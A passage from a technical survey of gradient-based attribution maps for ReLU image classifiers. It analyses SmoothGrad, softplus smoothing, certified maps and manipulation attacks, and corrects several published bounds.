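w · Φ(⟨w, x⟩ / (σ‖w‖)).

The plain gradient jumps from 0 to w at the border. Smoothing replaces the jump with an S-shaped rise whose width is proportional to σ. If x moves along w at unit speed, the argument of Φ grows at rate 1/σ. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so the map changes at a rate of at most

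‖w‖ / (σ√(2π)),

and it reaches this rate on the border. Moving x perpendicular to w changes nothing. The map always points along w, so smoothing affects only its length.

The example network adds a linear term to one such neuron with a bias. Its SmoothGrad map is (0.1, −4·Φ((x2 − 0.5)/σ)). The table shows this map at (1, 0), where the normal of the nearest boundary is (0.1, −4).

| σ | Averaged score | Share of positive votes | SmoothGrad | Angle to the normal |
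|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1.10 | 1.00 | (0.1, 0) | 89° |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | (0.1, 0.00) | 89° |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | (0.1, −0.63) | 7.5° |
| 5 | −5.92 | 0.55 | (0.1, −1.84) | 1.7° |

With σ = 0.1, the border of the linear region is five standard deviations away, so the noise almost never crosses it and smoothing barely changes the map. With σ = 0.5, about one noisy copy in six crosses the border. These copies turn the smoothed map to within 8 degrees of the true normal, although the map is still much shorter than the normal. The second feature, which scored zero in the saliency map, now scores higher than the first.

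With σ = 5 the direction is closer still, but the averaged score is −5.92, which puts the input in the negative class. The original network puts it in the positive class, and so does the vote, by 55% to 45%. The averaged score is negative because the score falls steeply above the border and rises only slowly in other directions, so the negative copies outweigh the more numerous positive ones. The map therefore explains a classifier that classifies this input differently from the original. The small angle is also specific to this example, where almost the whole boundary is one straight line. In a large network, noise this strong would mix the gradients of many unrelated pieces of boundary.

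The averaged score and the vote can disagree at moderate noise too. With σ = 0.5, the vote's certificate at (1, 0) is 0.775, which is the exact robustness radius of the original network, but the averaged score reaches zero after a move of 0.64. At (1, 0.7), for example, the original score is 0.3 and 56% of the votes are positive, while the averaged score is −0.16. Applying the vote's certificate to the averaged score would therefore give a false guarantee.

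### How fast the smoothed map can change

For a network with many neurons there is no closed form, but one can still bound the rate of change. Take two inputs x and x′ at a distance r. SmoothGrad averages the same gradients at both, under two Gaussian densities p and p′ with different centres. The difference between the maps is

∫ ∇f(y)·(p(y) − p′(y)) dy.

If the gradient is never longer than L, the length of this integral is at most L·∫|p − p′|. The integral of |p − p′| is twice the total variation distance between the two Gaussians, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they can give to the same event. For Gaussians with the same σ, this distance is 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, which is at most r/(σ√(2π)). SmoothGrad therefore changes by at most

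L·√(2/π)·r/σ, or about 0.80·L·r/σ.

No smaller constant works for every network. The function |⟨w, x⟩|, which two ReLUs can compute, has a gradient that flips from −w to w where ⟨w, x⟩ = 0, and its smoothed gradient changes at this rate there. The bound for one neuron is half as large because its gradient switches only between 0 and w.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* gives a smaller rate, L/(2σ), but |⟨w, x⟩| is a counterexample. The lemma behind that rate omits a factor of 2 when bounding the difference between two means. Restoring the factor gives L/σ, which is correct and only slightly weaker than the bound above. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, state the same L/σ for a loss averaged over noise in the network's weights.

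A different bound holds when the score itself is limited. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang and colleagues prove that if |f| is at most F everywhere, SmoothGrad changes at a rate of at most 2F/σ². The rate at which a gradient changes is a second derivative. Along any direction, the second derivative of the averaged score is the mean of

f(x + z)·(t² − 1)/σ²,

where t is the noise in that direction divided by σ. Both t² and 1 have a mean of 1, so the result cannot exceed 2F/σ². (The mean of |t² − 1| is 0.97, so one can replace the 2 with 0.97.) This bound falls faster with σ than the one based on L, and it applies to softmax probabilities with F = 1. The raw scores of ReLU networks usually have no upper limit on their size, and those of the example network have none.

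These bounds assume an exact average over the noise. With a fixed set of 50 noise samples, the map is again piecewise constant, with jumps between small pieces, though averaging divides the jump from each noisy copy of the input by 50. Drawing new samples for each input instead adds random error. In the example with σ = 0.5, the second entry of the map is −0.63, and an estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of about 0.21.

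### Softplus in place of noise

The averaging can also take place inside the network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, use the softplus function,

softplus(t) = log(1 + e^(βt)) / β,

which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. A larger β gives a sharper corner. The slope of softplus is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−βt)), which rises from 0 to 1 in much the same way as Φ. In one dimension, softplus is exactly the average of ReLU under noise with the logistic density

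β / (e^(βt/2) + e^(−βt/2))².

Dombrowski and colleagues extend this to a neuron with many inputs. Their theorem states that the gradient of ReLU(⟨w, x⟩), averaged over logistic noise, equals the gradient of a softplus neuron with parameter β/‖w‖. In the proof, they add independent logistic noise to each input and treat the combined noise along w as logistic. Unlike a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, which is still Gaussian, a weighted sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic unless w has only one non-zero entry. With many inputs of similar weight, the combined noise is close to Gaussian. The equality is therefore exact if the noise is defined as logistic along w, and otherwise it is a good approximation.

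Comparing softplus with SmoothGrad requires converting β into σ. The logistic density has a standard deviation of π/(√3·β), or about 1.81/β. Dombrowski and colleagues say that this density resembles a normal distribution with "variance" log(2)·√(2π)/β, which is about 1.74/β. This must be a standard deviation, because a variance would scale as 1/β². It also makes the two smoothed ReLUs equal at t = 0, where softplus is log(2)/β and a ReLU averaged over Gaussian noise is σ/√(2π). With β = 1.7/σ, the logistic curve and Φ differ by less than 0.01 everywhere.

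Dombrowski and colleagues use the equivalence to save time. They replace every ReLU in a trained network with softplus (β around 1) and use the altered network only to compute the map. This takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad requires one of each for every noise sample, typically 10 to 50. The theorem covers only one layer, but they found that the two methods gave visually similar maps in deeper networks.

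However, replacing ReLUs with softplus units changes the function the network computes. When its input is zero, a softplus unit outputs log(2)/β instead of the ReLU's zero, so later layers receive larger inputs than they did in training. As with the averaged score, the attribution map then describes a function that may assign the input a different label from the original network's.

### The theorem on smoothing and boundary normals

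Wang and colleagues combine the certificate with the softplus equivalence in Theorem 1 of their paper on boundary normals. Let g be the SmoothGrad map of a one-layer network ReLU(⟨w, x⟩), and let x′ be the closest adversarial example to x. Suppose g has at least some minimum length c at every point no farther from x than x′. Then, up to an approximation, the theorem states that

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ λ, with λ of order 1/σ.

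They conclude that SmoothGrad is close to the normal of the nearest boundary and comes closer as the noise grows.

The proof first replaces the Gaussian noise with logistic noise, which turns the neuron into a softplus neuron. A theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues then bounds the change in the gradient by a constant times β times the distance from x to x′. The proof replaces this distance with the certified radius R, which is proportional to σ if p_A and p_B stay fixed, and replaces β with a constant divided by σ². Multiplying σ by 1/σ² gives the 1/σ in the theorem being proved.

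Several of these steps fail. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, so an upper bound that contains the distance does not stay valid when the radius replaces it.

The certified radius applies to the majority vote, while g is the gradient of the averaged score. In the example network with σ = 0.5, the vote's certified radius is 0.775 but the averaged score's boundary is 0.64 away, so the radius is not a lower bound on the distance to that boundary.

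The conversion of β repeats the error about variance. Wang and colleagues set the standard deviation σ to the square root of log(2)·√(2π)/β, which makes β proportional to 1/σ². The correct conversion makes β proportional to 1/σ. The σ in the certified radius then cancels this factor, so the bound in the proof no longer shrinks as the noise grows.

The theorem borrowed from Dombrowski and colleagues does not apply either. It bounds the change in the gradient's direction between two points with the same score, using the distance between them along the surface of constant score. Wang and colleagues apply it to an input and its adversarial example, which generally have different scores. They also use it to bound the change in the whole gradient, and they use the straight-line distance.

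A correct version needs none of these steps. Let D be the distance from x to x′. The formula for one neuron gives

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖w‖·D / (σ√(2π)),

and the total-variation argument gives 0.80·L·D/σ for a ReLU network of any depth. Neither needs the minimum length c. If x′ is the nearest adversarial example of the original network, D does not depend on σ and the difference does shrink in proportion to 1/σ. The rate in the theorem therefore survives, and it holds for far more networks than the theorem covers.

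The interpretation is harder to defend than the corrected bound, which holds for any two inputs at distance D, whether or not one of them lies on a boundary. As σ grows, SmoothGrad approaches the same vector at every input, which is w/2 for one neuron and (0.1, −2) for the example network. The maps at x and x′ become similar because all maps do. For a single neuron, the map has the direction of w everywhere, so the theorem compares only lengths and cannot explain why a map would turn towards a normal.

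If x′ is instead the nearest point on the averaged score's own boundary, g(x′) is normal to that boundary and D depends on σ. In the example, D is 0.64 with σ = 0.5 and about 5.4 with σ = 5. This tenfold increase in σ lowers the bound only from 2.0 to 1.7, and the actual difference from 1.8 to 1.4.

Smoothing does tighten Proposition 1, the previous section's bound on the difference between gradient and normal, but the tighter bound applies to the averaged score's boundary instead of the network's. For the plain gradient at (1, 0), the bound was 6.2, too large to restrict the direction. For the averaged score with σ = 0.5, the map changes at a rate of at most 3.2, and the bound falls to 2.0. The normal at the nearest point of the averaged score's boundary has length 2.4, so the angle between it and the map is at most 57 degrees. The actual angle is about 7 degrees.

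### The check on ResNet-50

Wang and colleagues also tested the theorem on a ResNet-50 with 500 images. They drew 50 noise samples in advance and used the same samples for every image. They used a PGD attack to search for one perturbation that changed the label of as many noisy copies as possible. The attack ran for at most 40 steps, with a total perturbation of at most 3.0, and stopped when fewer than 10% of the copies kept the original label. They compared the SmoothGrad maps of the original and attacked images. The ℓ2 distance between the two maps fell as σ rose, which they take as confirmation that the theorem holds qualitatively for large networks.

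The trend agrees with the corrected bound, but it is weak evidence about boundaries because the bound predicts it for any two inputs at most 3.0 apart. Because of its stopping rule, the attack usually moves the image past the point where the vote changes, so the final image need not lie on the boundary of either smoothed classifier. The distance is also unnormalised, like the one between gradient and BSM. Averaging gradients that point in different directions shortens both maps, which by itself reduces the distance. A comparison with random perturbations of the same length, using cosine distance, would show whether the boundary matters.

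### What smoothing removes

One can write a score function as a sum of waves across the input space, where rapid waves describe sharp changes and slow waves describe gradual ones. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the size of a wave with frequency ω by e^(−σ²ω²/2), which nearly removes the rapid waves. Taking the gradient multiplies it by ω, which strengthens rapid waves relative to slow ones. The product of these two factors is largest at ω = 1/σ, so SmoothGrad mainly shows variation near that frequency and hides much faster variation.

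Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) use this account in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* to question whether the grain in saliency maps is noise. The sharp transitions in ReLU networks contain many high frequencies, which the plain gradient amplifies. If the network relies on this fine detail, a map without it looks better but describes a different, smoother function, which they call a surrogate. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the network's gradient and the surrogate's, summed over the data.

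The surrogate is implicit in many attribution methods, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap indirectly. They compute each map's expected frequency, which is high if the scores vary finely from pixel to pixel, and take the difference from the plain gradient's value. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet.

| Network and data | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
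|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| The same architecture with softplus (β = 0.9) | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency of the small ReLU network's maps by 27% but hardly changes that of the softplus network's maps. The softplus network's plain gradient is also less grainy than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map. The plain gradient involves no surrogate, and therefore no gap, because the smoothness is part of the trained model, unlike in the softplus replacement of Dombrowski and colleagues. Training in this comparison stopped at 60% validation accuracy, and without this cap the smoother networks ended up less accurate. On the two ImageNet models, SmoothGrad makes much less difference, about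 6% for ResNet-50 and under 1% for the transformer.

The estimate does not depend on where in the image the scores lie. Shifting a map sideways leaves its expected frequency unchanged, which Mehrpanah and colleagues list as an advantage, but this means the estimated gap would be zero even for a map shifted off the object. The link between fine variation across the image and sharp changes in the network's function is also partly heuristic, because it depends on strong correlation between neighbouring pixels and on an approximation of networks by kernel methods. The estimate measures how much fine variation a method removes more directly than how much information it loses.

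Ye and Farnia study a similar trade-off, with fidelity defined as closeness to the unsmoothed map. Their bound on the loss of fidelity is proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input features. Such a bound requires a gradient that changes gradually, which ReLU networks lack. Very close to a border, even tiny noise changes the map by about half the jump, so the worst-case error does not vanish as σ goes to zero. Ye and Farnia also trained networks on two disjoint parts of ImageNet. In the example they show, SmoothGrad made the two networks' maps much more alike but changed each map considerably. They recommend prioritizing fidelity when debugging a single misclassification and stability when studying patterns in the data.

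Moving the map away from the plain gradient makes it worse only if the plain gradient is the right description. In the example network with σ = 0.5, smoothing moves the map 0.63 away from the gradient, and this reveals the feature that can flip the label. Tests that change the input are more informative than measuring this distance. Myana and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with five path-based methods, including integrated gradients, on six ImageNet models. SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all six, with 0.183 against 0.395 for integrated gradients on a ResNet-101. But they did not test the unsmoothed gradient, so the result cannot show whether smoothing made the map worse.

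*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) varied the amount of smoothing from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST and measured infidelity, the squared error when the map is used to predict how perturbations change the score. As smoothing increased, infidelity first fell and then rose, while the map's sensitivity to changes in the input kept falling. The regression formula suggests that the best σ matches the size of the perturbations the map is supposed to explain, because SmoothGrad gives the best linear prediction of the score for Gaussian perturbations of size σ. A smaller σ makes the map too local, and a larger one makes it too coarse.

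## Stable predictions and stable attribution maps

A certificate for the majority vote guarantees that the label stays the same within a ball around the input, but it does not limit how much the attribution map can change there. The label depends on the sign of a score (or of the difference between two scores), while the saliency map depends on the slope of that score or difference. A function can keep the same sign throughout a large ball even if its slope changes many times.

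### A robust label with an unstable map, and the reverse

The function f(x1, x2) = 2 − |x1|, which two ReLUs can compute, is positive when x1 is between −2 and 2. Its gradient is (−1, 0) at (0.01, 0) and (1, 0) at (−0.01, 0), so moving the input by 0.02 reverses the attribution map. The robustness radius at (0.01, 0), which is the distance to the nearest change of label, is 1.99, about a hundred times as far.

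Plotting absolute values would hide this reversal, but it would not help with the function

h(x1, x2) = 2 − max(x1, x2).

The function h(x) = 2 − max(x1, x2) needs only one ReLU, because max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). Its gradient is (−1, 0) at (0.1, 0.09) and (0, −1) at (0.09, 0.1). These inputs are about 0.014 apart, and both have a score of 1.9 and a robustness radius of 1.9, but the attribution goes entirely to x1 at the first and entirely to x2 at the second.

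The converse case is a linear classifier, whose saliency map is the same at every input, including those next to the decision boundary. The averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, has a perfectly stable map but almost no resistance to attack. The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues come close to this case in practice. Their gradients changed direction slowly, but attacks fooled them almost as often as they fooled ordinary networks.

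Robustness and stability can still have a common cause. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang and colleagues point out that if the loss gradient is small throughout a ball, the label is hard to change and the map cannot change much in absolute terms. But a small gradient can still reverse direction, and software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so the displayed map can still change a lot. Large linear regions are a better common cause, because the map is constant inside each region. The regulariser of Croce and colleagues pushes region borders and the decision boundary away from the input, so it favours both robustness and stability.

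### Attacks that change the map and keep the label

Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that such instability is common in real image classifiers. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) summarises their finding that a small perturbation can greatly distort several kinds of gradient-based map while the class stays the same. The attacker searches a small ball around the image for the point whose map differs most from the original map, and accepts only points with the original label. Ghorbani and colleagues measured this difference in several ways, and their top-k attack, for example, tries to reduce the attribution of the k pixels that originally scored highest.

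Dombrowski and colleagues, also in 2019, steered the map towards a chosen target and added a term that keeps the network's outputs close to their original values rather than only preserving the label. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey treat it as well established that manipulations can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction.

These attacks follow the derivative of the map, which is a second derivative of the score. In a ReLU network this derivative is zero inside every linear region, so attackers commonly replace the ReLUs with softplus units during the search.

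The attacks work because the inputs with a given score form a surface that bends, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who moves along it leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient turns as much as the surface bends. The theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues bounds this turn by the surface's curvature and the distance travelled along it. In a ReLU network the surface is made of flat pieces, so it bends only at the borders of linear regions. The surface h = 1.9 has a right-angled corner at (0.1, 0.1), and the two inputs above lie on either side of it.

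Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps on a scale of 255. They measured the cosine distance between the attribution maps before and after the attack, plotted it against the logarithm of the attack size, and calculated the area under the curve. An area of 0 means no change, and an area of 3 would mean perpendicular maps at every size. The top-k attack gave an area of 0.93 for saliency maps multiplied by the input, equivalent to a turn of roughly 46 degrees at every size. The area was 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for SmoothGrad.

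An attack on the plain saliency map also transfers to methods that require more computation. On 200 images, perturbations aimed only at the saliency map produced an area of 0.79 for integrated gradients, about the same as a direct attack, but only 0.47 for SmoothGrad. An attacker can therefore disrupt integrated gradients without computing them.

### Does a Lipschitz score give a stable map?

A score is L-Lipschitz in a ball if the difference between its values at any two points in the ball is at most L times the distance between them. Wang and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the saliency map of such a score has a local Lipschitz constant λ of order L. If λ were at most a fixed multiple of L, limiting the slope of the score would be enough to stabilise the map.

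The proof takes the point x* in the ball where the ratio of map change to distance is largest. The gradients at x and x* each have length at most L, so they differ by at most 2L, which gives

λ ≤ 2L / ‖x − x*‖.

The paper concludes that λ is proportional to L, but the factor multiplying L is not a constant because the distance ‖x − x*‖ depends on the network and the input. In a ReLU network, the gradient cannot change before the nearest region border, at distance d_B. The inequality therefore becomes λ ≤ 2L/d_B, where d_B can be arbitrarily small.

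In the example network, L is 4.0, the length of (0.1, −4), in any ball that crosses the border. L stays the same for these balls as the point nears the border, but λ grows from 8 at (1, 0), which is 0.5 from the border, to 40 at (1, 0.4) and 400 at (1, 0.49). The function 2 − |x1| attains the bound, since its L is 1 and its λ is 2/d_B. A Lipschitz bound on the score therefore gives no uniform bound on the stability of a ReLU network's attribution map.

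The lemma in the proof also assumes a continuously differentiable score, which a ReLU network does not have. This is easy to fix, because the gradient norm is still at most L in every region that the ball enters. But the theorem fails even for smooth scores, because stability requires a bound on the second derivative, which a bound on the first does not provide. For example, 0.01·sin(100·x1) is smooth and 1-Lipschitz, but its slope goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.03.

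Wang and colleagues use the same inequality to argue that enough noise makes SmoothGrad more stable than the plain gradient. Their argument compares two upper bounds, but the plain gradient itself can still be more stable. For example, it is constant in a ball that lies inside one linear region, so smoothing can't make it more stable there.

### Penalising curvature during training

Wang and colleagues also propose smooth surface regularisation, a training penalty based on the second derivatives of the loss. When the input to a smooth function moves a small distance δ, the gradient changes by at most about δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Their training objective adds a multiple of the largest eigenvalue to the ordinary loss.

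The scores of a ReLU network have no second derivatives inside a linear region, but the cross-entropy loss does, because of its softmax. Its Hessian is

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ,

where p holds the class probabilities and the columns of W are the gradients of the class scores. The non-zero eigenvalues of H are also those of a matrix with one row per class, which makes the penalty cheap to compute.

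This Hessian describes the curvature of the softmax but not the region borders, where the saliency map of a ReLU network changes. With two classes, its largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)·‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the score difference. In the example network, this is 0.0019 at (1, 0) and 3.9 at (1, 0.7), so the penalty is close to zero at (1, 0) even though a border is half a unit away. The penalty behaves much like the gradient penalty, and training can also reduce it by making the classifier more confident.

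The penalty nevertheless helped in experiments. The table gives cosine-distance areas for a ResNet-20 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with saliency maps again multiplied by the input. IG-NORM is an earlier regulariser that directly penalises changes in integrated gradients.

| Training | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch | Top-k attack | Attack of Dombrowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not given | not given | 0.70 | 0.72 |
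| Smooth surface regularisation | 81.2% | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5% | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The comparison with adversarial training is unfair. The training perturbations had an ℓ2 length of 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, equivalent to changing a single colour value by a quarter of a step. The attacks on the maps could change every value by at least 2 steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training gives much more stable maps when pixels run from 0 to 1, where the same number means a perturbation 255 times as large. Under the top-k attack on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained against changes of up to 8 steps had an area of 0.31, a third of the ordinary network's 0.93.

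Levine and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps almost no more stable on MNIST. They attacked the maps of a small convolutional network and measured how many of the top quarter of pixels stayed there. The overlap was 58.5% with adversarial training and 57.3% without it. But their attack had an ℓ2 length of 10, which is about a third of the length of a typical digit even if the unit is one standard deviation of pixel intensity, as in their CIFAR-10 test. Adversarial training probably stabilises maps against perturbations of roughly the size used in training and does little against larger ones. Training aimed at the maps themselves raised the overlap to more than 80% under the same attack.

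### Certified maps

Attacks can only show that a map is unstable. To guarantee stability for a ReLU network, one can compute the distance d_B from the input within which the saliency map stays exactly the same. Levine and colleagues attribute a certificate of this kind to Lee and colleagues. This kind of certificate requires access to the network's units, and d_B is usually tiny in large networks.

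Levine and colleagues instead certify a map averaged over Gaussian noise, extending the majority-vote certificate of Cohen and colleagues from labels to scores between 0 and 1. Let aᵢ be the averaged score of pixel i. Their lemma states that Φ⁻¹(aᵢ) changes by at most ρ/σ when the image moves by ρ. In the worst case one pixel falls by this amount while another rises by it, so pixel i certainly stays above pixel j if

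Φ(Φ⁻¹(aᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ aⱼ.

With ρ/σ = 0.2, for example, a pixel with a score of 0.5 stays above every pixel whose score is below 0.34.

The inequality guarantees a minimum top-K overlap. If it holds between the pixels ranked i and 2K − i, at least i of the top K pixels stay in the top K. To see why, suppose one of the i highest pixels drops out. Every pixel in the new top K must then rank above it, so none of them was originally ranked 2K − i or lower. Only K − i − 1 of the remaining candidates come from outside the original top K, so at least i + 1 of its members must stay.

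The guarantee requires many samples. With the usual 50 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the error in each average can reach 0.395, so two scores must differ by at least 0.79 before one can certify anything. Levine and colleagues use 8,192 copies, which reduces the error to 0.031. Even then, the guarantee for SmoothGrad, with absolute gradients scaled to a maximum of 1, was vacuous. They therefore set the highest-scoring pixels in each noisy map to one and the rest to zero before averaging. A pixel's score is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranks near the top, and this sparsified SmoothGrad has useful certificates.

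These certificates cover ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. That allows a change of about 8 steps out of 255 in one colour value, or about a fiftieth of a step in every colour value. When Levine and colleagues attacked maps on CIFAR-10 with larger perturbations, a relaxed version of their method produced more stable maps than SmoothGrad, but they were about as stable as maps made by averaging squared gradients, which has no useful certificate.

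An overlap guarantee does not identify the pixels that will stay. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify single pixels by treating attribution as segmentation, the task of giving each pixel a class. A pixel's class in a noisy map is "important" if it ranks in the top K% and "unimportant" otherwise. If the probability of one class is above a threshold τ, the pixel keeps that class for every perturbation shorter than

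R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ).

Otherwise the method abstains. With τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.15 the radius is 0.10, and more noise extends it to 0.17 or 0.22. Each image requires 100 noisy maps. These take little compute with gradients, but RISE, which tests the network on randomly masked images, uses 6,000 masks per map and so needs 600,000 forward passes. Raising τ to 0.95 would give a larger radius, but at that threshold no attribution method had any certified pixels. Even 100 unanimous votes are too few, because a class with a probability of exactly 0.95 would produce them 0.6% of the time and the certificate allows an error of only 0.1%.

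Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. When computed at the input, the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. RISE had the most, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers by fixed redistribution rules. Anani and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' poor results to their dependence on the size of the input, but the plain gradient isn't multiplied by the input. Jumps in the gradient between linear regions are a more likely cause.

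A certificate guarantees only that a pixel's rank is stable, so the pixels of a map that does not depend on the image are easy to certify. At the last convolutional layer, the plain gradient was among the most certifiable methods, but its maps were nearly useless. They showed almost the same grid pattern for every image, and in a test with four photographs arranged in a square, they located the right photograph no more often than chance. At the input, few of the gradient's pixels received a certificate, but these located the right photograph better than the certified pixels of any other method.

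### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

Whether a map counts as stable also depends on what its change is compared with. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) distinguishes input-side from output-side stability. Input-side stability is how similar the map stays when noise is added to the image. Output-side stability is measured by Relative Output Stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores. A high ROS means that the map changes a lot while the scores hardly change.

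They trained three versions of each network, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and a smoothing block. The smoothing block blurs the feature maps after the first convolutional or residual block with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original feature maps. The table gives saliency-map results averaged over 1,000 images that all three versions classified correctly. Each cell lists the values as ordinary / adversarial / adversarial with smoothing.

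| Data | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Gini index | ROS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

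On all three datasets, adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier under input noise but worsened ROS. Adversarial training makes the scores much less sensitive to the input, and ROS rises (worsens) whenever the scores become steadier by a larger factor than the map does. The ROS result is best read as evidence that adversarial training stabilises the output more than the explanation, not that the maps changed more.

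Smoothing improved input-side stability further. It also lowered ROS, though never to the ordinary network's level for saliency maps, and by only 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Other filters gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, for instance, a median filter lowered ROS to 10.01 for saliency maps but raised it for integrated gradients, from 9.19 with adversarial training alone to 11.94.

Bhusal and colleagues motivate smoothing with a bound for a one-layer model f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩). The model's saliency map changes at a rate of at most ‖w‖² times the largest second derivative of H. For softplus, that maximum is β/4, which grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU, so the bound is only a heuristic for ReLU networks.

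They also showed saliency maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students did not know which network had produced each map. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision at 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 with smoothing. They rated their trust in the classification at 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's.

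Adversarial training therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust, while smoothing mainly made the maps seem more complete. Some students described the adversarial maps as sharp but missing parts of the object. The study measured impressions and did not ask participants to predict what the network would do, so it cannot show whether their trust was justified.

### Stability from the learning rate

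Raising the learning rate can also stabilise maps, without any penalty or attack (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*). The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. Gradient descent overshoots where the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights exceeds about 2/η, so large steps favour weights around which the loss is flatter.

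This flatness carries over to the input through the first layer, which computes W₁x, so a small change in x has the same effect as a suitable change in W₁. The loss's curvature with respect to x is at most ‖W₁‖²/‖x‖² times its curvature with respect to W₁. Flatter weights therefore help as long as a larger learning rate does not also make W₁ grow too much. Their Proposition 1 deals with this by assuming that ‖x‖²/‖W₁‖² plus similar terms for the later layers does not shrink as the learning rate rises. It also assumes that training is close to convergence and that the loss is twice continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks.

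The effect appeared in a ResNet-50 anyway. The table gives results on Imagenette. Sensitivity is the largest change an attack could make to the map's direction (0 for no change, 2 for a reversal), minus a penalty for changing the outputs.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
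| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activation swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

A large learning rate matched the curvature penalty with about a quarter of the computation. Sensitivity varied widely, with a spread of 0.2 for the large learning rate and 0.3 for adversarial training, so the gap between these two is less certain than the gap to ordinary training. The comparison does not include accuracy under attack, so it cannot show whether the steadier maps came with more robust labels.

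The network with the replaced activation had perfectly stable attribution maps, but it was no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. A map computed by replacing ReLU with softplus, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, may therefore describe a function that classifies no better than chance.

For vision transformers, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the gains in gradient maps often did not extend to maps made from softmax attention weights. Large learning rates let attention concentrate on fewer parts of the image, so an attacker can shift it more. Replacing softmax with an unnormalised form of attention restored the benefit.

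### Stability gained by flattening the map

A method can also increase stability by making the map less specific. Myana and colleagues modify integrated gradients so that each step along the path divides the change in score among the pixels with weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where g is the gradient at that step and τ is now a temperature. A larger τ makes the weights more equal. Their theorem shows that the part of the map's instability due to changing weights shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, but it assumes a Lipschitz gradient, which ReLU networks lack.

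On a ResNet-101, they applied 50 random perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel to each of 100 images. The largest change in the map averaged 0.000086, compared with 0.687 for integrated gradients, an 8,000-fold improvement. Most of this improvement comes from scale, because spreading the attribution over all the pixels makes every score small. When they divided the change in the map by the map's length and the change in the image by the image's length, the values were 1.07 and 30.3, a 28-fold improvement. SmoothGrad was about five times as stable as integrated gradients by the absolute measure but a third as stable by the relative one.

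As the temperature τ grows, every pixel's score approaches the same share of the total, so the map distinguishes less and less between pixels. In their tests, localisation and faithfulness were best at τ of about 3 and fell at higher temperatures, while the maps stayed stable.

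## Why training against bounded perturbations makes gradients sparse

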